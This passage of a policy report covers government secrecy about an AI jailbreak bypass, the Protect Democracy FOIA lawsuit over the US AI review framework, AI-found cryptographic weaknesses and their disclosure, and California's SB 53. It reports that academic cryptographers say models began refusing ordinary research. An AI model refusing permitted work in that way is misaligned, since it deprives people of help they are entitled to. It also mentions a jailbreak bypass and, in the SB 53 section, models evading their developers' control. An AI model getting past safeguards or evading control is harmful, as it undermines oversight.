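| About 19 June | Whether government testers had confirmed the bypass or tried it on other models, and what Anthropic had to fix | Bloomberg's copy of the letter and remarks by unnamed officials |
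| After 30 June | CAISI's conclusions, the reasons for lifting the controls, and any conditions | Anthropic's technical account, a post by Lutnick, and Kessler's testimony |

Lutnick's letter contained no technical details, so publishing it on the first day would have given attackers nothing to use. News that a bypass existed might have sent hackers looking for it, but Anthropic announced the bypass that same evening, and by 10 p.m. nobody could use the model. The technique might still have worked on other companies' models, which was a good reason to withhold the prompts but not the government's conclusion about how serious they were.

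On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Most were about dates, legal powers, criteria and who would decide on restoring access, and officials could have answered these in public. Perhaps three concerned evidence that might need protection, such as the technical evaluations and the basis for suspecting military-intelligence use. The members offered a classified meeting to discuss those.

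The government had even less reason to stay silent once Anthropic had blocked the technique. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had suggested public guidance on the threat, the remedy and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce could also publish a general control with technical thresholds for every developer. Instead, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Other developers could not learn from his post how to avoid the same order.

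Almost everything the public knows about the jailbreak therefore comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain if people think it was trivial. Officials may have evidence that it was not, but they have left Anthropic's account largely unanswered.

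## The lawsuit to obtain the text of the US framework

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic became public because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Nobody has published the government's framework for reviewing frontier models, so Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act.

The act requires an agency to release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify its refusal. Judges review the refusal afresh and read the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case. In this lawsuit, the government has claimed four exemptions and released none of the 60 pages it found.

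### From the request to the refusal

Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to four agencies on 7 August: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It asked for the framework's text and legal authority, the names of the companies involved, and similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. The group cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that President Trump took a close interest in how much companies donated to his political causes. It offered no evidence that donations had affected any review, but outsiders cannot rule that out without the criteria or the companies' names.

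The group asked the agencies to speed up its request. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". This is plausible because the office's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) shows a backlog of 144 requests in a quarter when only 13 arrived. BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request, and the science office asked the group to resubmit it by another route.

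Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the unclassified procedures, terms and names, but not classified information, including the benchmark and the threshold for covered models. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the judge to order the records' release by 30 September, arguing that they would lose their value within weeks as new models went through the review.

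By mid-September the science office had produced 132 pages. Protect Democracy gave a copy to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who found nearly everything of interest blacked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

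On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the terms GOLD EAGLE had given AI companies, and the legal authority for both programmes. The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

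The science office alone produced the 132 pages, heavily redacted, in response to the original, broader request. The 60 pages are what all four agencies found in response to the narrower one. The two sets may overlap, but the 60 pages include at least one record from 17 September, after Marcus had described the first set.

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. The refusal took twelve weeks, which is fairly quick. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Education Department averaged 171 days to complete even a simple request.

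### What the index gives away

It is hard to argue that the government should release a document you have never seen. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington therefore required agencies to describe each record they withhold, name the exemption they are claiming and explain why it applies. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. The one in this case covers three groups of records:

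| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index was the most informative official document about the framework up to that point. It shows that the framework is only seven pages long. According to Axios, the framework was supposed to set out requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and how companies and officials would decide which models it covers. That leaves about a page for each topic, which is consistent with leaks suggesting that the framework does not clearly define its main terms.

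The dates of the 28 messages show that by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling laboratories which partners had clearance for early access. They were therefore making these decisions before they had finished the rules. Axios and OpenAI had given different accounts of whether the government approved the partners for the GPT-5.6 preview, which began on 26 June. The index does not name the laboratories, but its description of the messages fits Axios' account that the government approved them better than it fits OpenAI's.

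One of the 28 is a letter from the Commerce Department. It may be Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which listed the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5.

The only document the government cited on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE was the draft order, dated nine days before the president signed the final version. The draft includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, about legal powers. Either nobody wrote a separate legal analysis once the framework existed, or the search did not find one. The index also lists no terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

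To obtain a passage, Protect Democracy has to defeat every exemption the government claims for it, because one valid exemption is enough to withhold the passage. This is why agencies often claim several at once.

### Exemption 1 and "grave damage"

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. A court checks whether officials may classify the subject, whether someone with the authority to classify the information did, and whether officials can describe the harm that release would cause.

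The October letter warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". No classification level uses that phrase. Secret requires "serious damage" and Top Secret "exceptionally grave damage", so it is unclear which level the government is claiming. The wording may be only a mistake, and a court would not order release because of a missing word, but a judge would want a sworn statement of who classified each record, when and at what level.

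On 3 August, a White House official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, and staff went through it with companies the next day. If it was already classified, the official's remark was misleading and everyone at that meeting needed a clearance. If officials classified it after Protect Democracy's request of 7 August, the rules allowed them to do so only document by document, with a senior official directing the decision.

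Third, the framework may be mostly unclassified but mention the secret threshold. The government could then black out the threshold, which Protect Democracy has not requested.

The case for classifying the partners' names is stronger, because a full list could guide attackers and would show which hospitals or power companies lack early access. Officials may classify a compilation even when each item in it is harmless on its own. However, GPT-5.6 has been on general sale since July, so an attacker would now gain much less from learning who had it in June.

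### Exemption 3 and the information-sharing law

Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that other statutes require them to keep secret. A court decides whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it, without considering whether release would do any harm, which makes this exemption attractive to agencies. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted, including one that covers the organisation and employees of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

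For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to warn officials about attacks. The act almost certainly qualifies, since it requires agencies to withhold the information it covers and explicitly cites the exemption. But it covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. An indicator might be a malicious internet address or a description of a software flaw. Officials wrote the framework's rules themselves, and a list of partners does not describe an attack. The government could argue that the framework's security rules for storing models are defensive measures, but those rules did not come from a company, and the argument would not apply to the other pages.

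The act is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended it twice, the second time to 30 September 2026. When Protect Democracy filed its suit, the Senate had passed a further extension to 11 December, and the House was expected to follow. Even if the act lapsed again, the government could still rely on it, because it continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force, and all 30 records date from before 30 September.

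### Are the partners a company's customers?

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from somebody else. For decades, courts usually required an agency to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the government how much each shop received from food stamps. The court held that such information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too.

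According to the index, the partners' names are withheld because they come from confidential customer lists that the laboratories gave the cyber director's office for national security purposes. This helps the government's case, because companies do keep customer lists private. The framework was also supposed to contain promises of confidentiality, though the public cannot read them.

But the 28 messages went from the government to the laboratories. If OpenAI sends an agency a list of customers, the list is OpenAI's information, but the decision that 20 of them may use a model early is the agency's. Exemption 4 can still protect company information that an official repeats, so the names might stay secret, but it gives little reason to hide how many organisations the government approved or when.

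Whether the government can withhold the partners' names is a closer question. The dispute in *Argus Leader* was about the sales of participating shops, whose names and addresses the government had already released. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the Bureau of Prisons had not shown that the identities of companies supplying an execution drug were commercial information. The possibility that exposure would hurt their business was not enough. A laboratory's customer list looks more obviously commercial, so the government may still win on this point, though it would lose for any partner that had announced its own participation.

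The explanation also suggests that officials may have chosen partners from lists of the laboratories' existing customers. If so, they may never have considered a rural hospital or community bank that was not a customer, although the executive order names such organisations among those that agencies should help.

### Exemption 5 and secret rules

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal documents that they could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government cites three privileges under it, which cover officials' deliberations, legal advice, and communications with the president and close advisers.

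The government has a good case for withholding the draft order. Officials need to be able to discuss a bad idea before the president rejects it, and the draft contains legal advice. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that releasing such a document would foreseeably harm the interest the exemption protects, but that should not be difficult here.

The framework is different because it is the result of the deliberations. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 does not cover the rules and policies an agency has adopted, since the public has an interest in knowing them. In 2001 it ruled that some papers Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department were not internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI companies were also pursuing their own interests when they commented on the draft framework and reviewed the final version.

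The government may answer that the framework is voluntary and therefore not law. But officials presumably follow it when they decide whether a model is covered and who gets early access, which would make it a working policy even if no company has to obey it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects more broadly, finding "secret, voluntary rules" indefensible for such important technology, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

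The presidential privilege is the government's best argument, because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. The Department of Homeland Security invoked it in *Council on American-Islamic Relations v. US Citizenship and Immigration Services* to withhold all of a similar document, a report required by a 2017 executive order. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development that the White House had circulated widely among agencies. The judge saw a danger of governing by secret law. The AI framework has circulated further than that directive did, since companies have seen it too.

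### Must the government release the harmless parts?

Even a valid exemption does not usually cover a whole document. An agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the protected passages, and the government maintains in its letter that the 60 pages contain no such part.

This is probably its weakest position. The index has already disclosed the framework's title and date. Axios reported that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, and it is hard to see how publishing that could damage national security. Only an official disclosure, not a leak, obliges the government to confirm the text, but a judge may still ask why such a sentence needs protection. In the 28 messages, which average less than two pages each, officials could black out the partners' names and leave the dates, the laboratory and the number of organisations.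 The science office separated at least a few harmless details in September.

In an August letter, a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The framework could follow the same format.

### What a judge can do

A judge who finds the index too vague can order a better one, or a sworn statement explaining each claim. The judge can also read the records privately (*in camera* inspection). Congress confirmed this power for classified records in 1974, after the Supreme Court had ruled that judges could not use it to question a classification. Judges tend to avoid private inspection when there are thousands of pages, but a judge could read these 60 pages in an afternoon without revealing anything to Protect Democracy.

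Judges may still be reluctant to overrule the government. The act tells them to decide afresh, but in national security cases they give substantial weight to officials' predictions of harm and generally accept an explanation that is logical or plausible. The law professor Paul Verkuil found that in the 1990s district courts reversed agencies in only about one in ten of all information cases. The rate for classified records is probably lower. The Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) describes a case in which a court accepted Exemptions 1 and 3 based on an index and a sworn statement. However, that case concerned intelligence sources and methods, and the agency had withheld only portions of a letter that another agency had already released in part.

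Protect Democracy therefore has a fairly good chance of getting some of the framework, but a much lower chance of getting the partners' names. It may not get either soon, because the government could appeal and ask to keep the records secret in the meantime. A court also cannot order officials to write down something they never recorded. If the seven pages contain no criteria for choosing partners, a rejected hospital might still not learn why it was turned away, even if the lawsuit succeeds completely.

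## Withholding security flaws found by AI

The case for secrecy is much stronger for a method of breaking encryption than for the framework that Protect Democracy wants to read, which is a set of rules, most of which would be no use to an attacker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government before announcing them. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

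Few people want those methods published immediately. But the NSA, which first made the discoveries public, breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could exploit a flaw that everyone else needs to fix.

### A week of partial warnings

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems believed to be very hard to solve. The two main families are RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics. Organisations were already slowly moving to these standards when the warnings began.

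| Date | Source | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and sensitive US networks should switch faster |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | NIST | It remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would bring forward the retirement of older ones |
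| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect the post-quantum standards |

Many people confused the secret findings with an unrelated theoretical attack that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That attack targeted the mathematics behind the new standards, and outside cryptographers judged it to be no threat in practice. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. A US official told people they did not need to hoard food.

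The joint statement leaves out details that matter to users, including how much easier an attack becomes and whether the two companies found the same weakness. It also withholds the "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders cannot work out how long the government knew before it warned the public.

Outsiders soon made guesses about the algorithms. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some widely used to secure websites (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the choice of methods that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his analysis and a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said Cloudflare had been briefed, and he told people to assume that both RSA and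 elliptic curves were affected.

Valsorda may be wrong, since the government had not approved the flagged methods for those networks anyway. But a foreign intelligence service can interpret the guidance at least as well as he can. Leaving out the names therefore gave little protection against the most capable attackers, and a hospital's IT department still does not know which systems to replace first.

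### What the British confirmation is worth

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

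The NCSC's confirmation is reasonably good evidence that the flaw exists, because the agency employs people who can judge such a claim and would lose credibility if the claim were false. But Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves or had only read the American assessment. If they only read it, the confirmation adds much less than a second test would, because they could have repeated any mistake in the original.

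The claim that the weakness was "new" deserves less weight than the claim that it was "valid". The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which also breaks codes and works closely with the NSA. If GCHQ or the NSA had already known of the weakness, its officials could hardly have said so at a press briefing. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew.

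The confirmation also doesn't help the public judge whether the secrecy is justified. Asked who made the discovery and why its details were not public, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA". British users of the affected algorithms therefore cannot get an answer from their own government, and they cannot vote in elections for the US government, which could provide one.

The companies' actions are better evidence of how serious the finding is than officials' statements. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla also sped up. Companies would be unlikely to do such expensive work for a trivial finding. However, the NCSC did not change its timetable, which gives the end of 2030 as the date for the highest-priority systems, so the finding is probably serious but not an emergency.

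### Why Anthropic could publish the attack on HAWK

Anthropic handled an earlier discovery very differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing.

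The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a 128-bit scheme to 64 bits divides that work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

Anyone could check the result. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that Anthropic could send people the code and let them confirm that it recovered keys from a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler attacks are harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert has to make sure that it proves the right statement. Outsiders have neither the code nor a proof for the December findings.

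Nobody was using HAWK, so publishing the attack put nobody at risk. It also stopped a weak scheme from becoming a standard. When people already depend on an algorithm, criminals and spies can use a published attack until everyone has replaced the algorithm. Replacement can take years, because the algorithm is built into browsers, bank cards, factory equipment and much else.

Keeping quiet about a flaw also does more harm when the algorithm is already in use. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. The longer people use weak encryption, the more those adversaries will eventually be able to read, and replacing the algorithm afterwards does not protect messages already copied. Deployment is therefore a reason to delay publishing the method, but also to issue the warning quickly and make it specific enough to act on.

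An attack is safer to publish if it doesn't work on the version people use. In July, Anthropic also published an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This was safe because the attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one.

### How researchers normally disclose a flaw

Security researchers have a well-established compromise between silence and immediate publication, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes like this:

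1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the product, or to a coordinator such as CISA.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw, and the two sides agree on a date for publication.
3. The maintainer writes a repair while everyone keeps quiet.
4. The maintainer releases the repair, and the researcher or coordinator publishes a description of the flaw.

A disclosure deadline gives a company a reason to fix a flaw. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, if a company does not respond or will not set a reasonable timetable, the agency may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the company, even if no fix exists. Without that threat, a company could leave its customers exposed indefinitely while claiming that the delay was responsible.

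Cryptography does not fit this procedure well. A mathematical weakness in an algorithm cannot be patched, and no single maintainer is responsible for it. Thousands of organisations have to switch to another algorithm, and telling them all in confidence would amount to telling everyone, so somebody has to choose who hears early. Cloudflare was told early, but there is no public list of the others. Soghoian believes the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

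Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first step by reporting the weaknesses promptly and in private. But they reported them to a government, which has interests of its own, and they have not announced a date for publishing the rest.

### How US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

When the US government learns of a flaw the public does not know about, it can tell the maintainer or keep the flaw for spying, police work or military operations. Agencies decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

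An agency submits the flaw with a recommendation. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, passes it to the other agencies, and those with a stake have five working days to agree or object. If they cannot settle the matter, the Equities Review Board decides by majority vote, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. Ten bodies sit on the board:

- the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy
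- the CIA
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Office of Management and Budget

When US officials decide whether to withhold a security flaw, they consider how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and whether a repair is practical. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. They also consider the effect on American companies and foreign relations if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public.

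In 2017, the White House defended the US government's process for deciding whether to withhold security flaws. It called weighing the risks and benefits a vital responsibility and said no other nation had a process as advanced or as transparent. Some withheld flaws probably yield intelligence that saves lives, and the public will rarely hear about those cases.

The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept secret for years. After it leaked, attackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The flaw was valuable to the NSA because so many people ran Windows, which is also why it did so much harm once others had it. A weakness in common encryption would be both valuable and dangerous for the same reason.

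Very few figures are public. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. This sounds reassuring, but it does not say how serious the other 9% were or how long the agency used the 91% first. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives a count for the 2023 fiscal year:

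| Fiscal year 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers or the public | 39 |
| of which new submissions | 29 |
| of which reconsidered from earlier years | 10 |
| Disclosed flaws known to have been repaired | Unknown |

About a quarter of the 39 disclosed flaws came from earlier years, so agencies had probably kept those secret at first and later changed their minds. The charter requires agencies to reconsider each withheld flaw every year, and these disclosures suggest that the reviews sometimes have an effect. But the appendix does not say how many flaws agencies withheld, so readers cannot tell whether the 39 were nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction. The intelligence committees receive a more detailed classified report, which includes the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review through loopholes, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's *U.S.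 Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

*After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the government must change how it retains security flaws because AI will find so many more of them. A board that debates flaws one at a time could not keep up if models found thousands, so a default rule would have to replace most of its votes. Whoever set that default would then have more influence over which flaws are withheld than the board's ten members.

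### Would the cryptography findings go to a vote?

It is unclear whether the December findings went through the process. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which seems to include one that a company reports. But it exempts flaws that researchers report to CISA for disclosure, because CISA already intends to make them public. A laboratory's finding could therefore be exempt if reported to CISA but subject to a vote if reported to the NSA. Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they told "the US government".

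Under an older version of the policy, an agency could also classify its copy of a company's report. In that version, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the U.S. government (2015) told agencies to classify flaws "as appropriate" under their own rules before the process began, including flaws that the private sector had disclosed to them. The company would still have its own copy of the report.

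The laboratory's copy of the finding is an important safeguard because the laboratory can warn people about the flaw even if the NSA would prefer that it did not. When the NSA finds a flaw by itself, it can keep the flaw secret for years.

### What Glasswing and GOLD EAGLE do

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners use its model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have anything similar. A partner that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling any government. But Anthropic chooses which organisations get this head start, and a small software project it did not select may end up with flaws that only the partners know about. The most important term in such a programme is what a partner must do when it finds a flaw in somebody else's software.

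GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the June executive order, puts the government between the laboratories that find flaws and the maintainers who repair them. If three laboratories find the same flaw, the clearinghouse can send the maintainer one report instead of three, and it can prioritize the most dangerous flaws for repair. But it also collects unrepaired flaws in one place, which foreign spies would want to access and American intelligence agencies might want to search.

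The terms for companies are still secret, so outsiders do not know whether the NSA can search the reports, how soon the clearinghouse must tell a maintainer, or whether the equities process applies. Officials could answer these questions without describing any flaw. The simplest rule would extend CISA's exemption to everything GOLD EAGLE receives, so that every report from a company goes to the maintainer without a vote on whether to keep the flaw secret.

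A related proposal covers what models can do as well as the flaws they find. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested that developers and other testers report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator, which would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to defend against them. A laboratory might report, for example, that an unreleased model can find weaknesses in standard encryption, before anyone knows how many it will find.

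Withholding would give defenders more time, but a capability is harder to deal with than a flaw. A flaw no longer matters once everyone has replaced the broken algorithm, but the AI would still be able to break the next one, and other developers will probably have the same ability within months. A coordinator could keep a flaw secret until it is repaired, but no repair would mark the end of secrecy for a capability, so the proposal needs a set date for telling the public.

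### When the first to know also breaks codes

The NSA's warning in December is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the discovery to itself, but it is not conclusive. Many foreign networks will take years to change their encryption, so the agency could issue an honest warning and still exploit the weakness in the meantime.

The NSA's reported plans for future research are more troubling. A Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed people who said the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at any significant findings. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA has disputed the reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026,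 *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the October date is right, the agency may have known of a serious weakness for a month or more before the public warning. It could sensibly have spent that time checking the mathematics and preparing guidance, but it could also have used the weakness. The companies' refusal to give dates leaves both possibilities open, and it is hard to see how disclosing the month of discovery would help an attacker.

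A clearance requirement could also change who controls a finding. If the researchers work under a government contract, or the rules give an agency control over their results, the government may be able to classify what they find. The laboratory would then lose its freedom to warn people, which is the main safeguard against an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He has a point that a private company should not decide alone when to expose the world's banks. But the decision need not belong to the government's code-breakers. The Jerusalem Post notes that the Commerce Department has historically controlled the spread of cryptography.

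In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), who works in academic cryptography, fears that the restrictions could stifle the field. Grubbs reports that models have begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research that they would have assisted with weeks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own testing by arguing that systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, but they are also adding safeguards to stop their models from developing new attacks. Some limits on anonymous customers make sense, but if they extend to academics, the people best able to check the government's account will lose the tools to do so.

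### Deadlines, independent members and later publication

A single deadline would not have worked for the December findings. Forty-five days is too short to replace cryptography everywhere, but the end of 2030, Britain's target for moving its most important systems, is far too late. Two American laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, so a foreign one may well do the same before then. Separate deadlines for the warning and the method would be better. The government could name the affected algorithms and give a rough idea of the danger within about a month. The method could stay secret until the most critical systems had moved, with a review every six months.

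Someone other than the NSA would have to approve each extension. A deadline also has little force unless the company can publish the findings when it expires, so a rule that let the agency classify them would defeat the deadline.

Independent members would address the conflict of interest more directly. Amy Gaudion, a law professor, argued in an essay from about 2021 that the secretariat should move from the NSA to CISA, and that industry should have a say in the board's decisions. Moving the secretariat would take the paperwork away from an interested party, but the same ten bodies would still vote, and CISA has since lost a third of its staff. Industry members would bring useful knowledge, but they might sell products that contain the flaw or depend on government contracts. Academic cryptographers would therefore be a better choice for a case like this one.

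Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to speak publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. Without revealing the attack, the cryptographers could tell the public which systems to replace first and whether they agree with the official assessment. If they are forbidden to speak, their involvement might still improve the decision, but it would give nobody else a reason to trust it.

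Publishing the findings later would let outsiders check whether the weakness was as serious as officials had claimed and whether the delay was reasonable. It would not protect people whose messages an agency or a criminal had already read. It would also depend on the companies and officials publishing an accurate account of what they knew at the time.

Laboratories could remedy that last problem fairly simply with cryptography. Each could run its full report through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and publish the string now. Nobody can recover the report from the string, but when the laboratory releases the report, anyone can run the same function and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Adding a short random passage to the end of the report before hashing it would stop people from testing guesses about its contents. Anthropic and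 OpenAI could do this in an afternoon. If the report included the date on which they told the government, the public would eventually learn how long the NSA knew about the weakness before it was made public.

The equities process needs better statistics too. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) found that the process lacked sufficient accountability, transparency and public trust. Gaudion proposes that agencies report how many flaws they withhold, for what purpose and for how long, and that an inspector general audit the decisions every year. Totals alone would not show whether an agency had disclosed 39 trivial flaws and withheld one that gave access to half the world's computers, but an auditor who could see the individual cases would notice.

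## Confidential reports under California and New York law

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves whom to tell about the weaknesses they found in common encryption, but California no longer gives companies that choice for some other dangers. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required AI developers to publish safety documents and report certain incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Most of what companies report stays confidential, and both laws define an incident so narrowly that the best-known AI accidents of 2026 may not count as one.

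### What developers have to publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The framework must cover ten subjects, including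 the developer's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

Developers must also produce a transparency report for each new model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

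The leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as SB 53 acknowledges. The main change is that they must now follow them. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But the act sets no minimum level of safety, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less in its framework.

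### Redactions and summaries

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Readers can therefore at least tell whether a redaction removed a network diagram or a test result. However, the act does not assign anyone to check the redactions or require the company to send the state an unredacted copy. The attorney general could presumably demand one in an investigation, which would explain the five-year rule. Trade secrets are the most worrying ground for redaction, because a company can invoke them even when disclosure would not endanger the public.

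A company may not need to redact awkward details. The transparency report only has to contain summaries, so its writers can omit those details without marking a gap. A summary must not be misleading, but an accurate one can still leave out what an expert would most want to know.

### What only the state sees

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They could be the most valuable documents the act produces, because they cover models that nobody outside the company can use.

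Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

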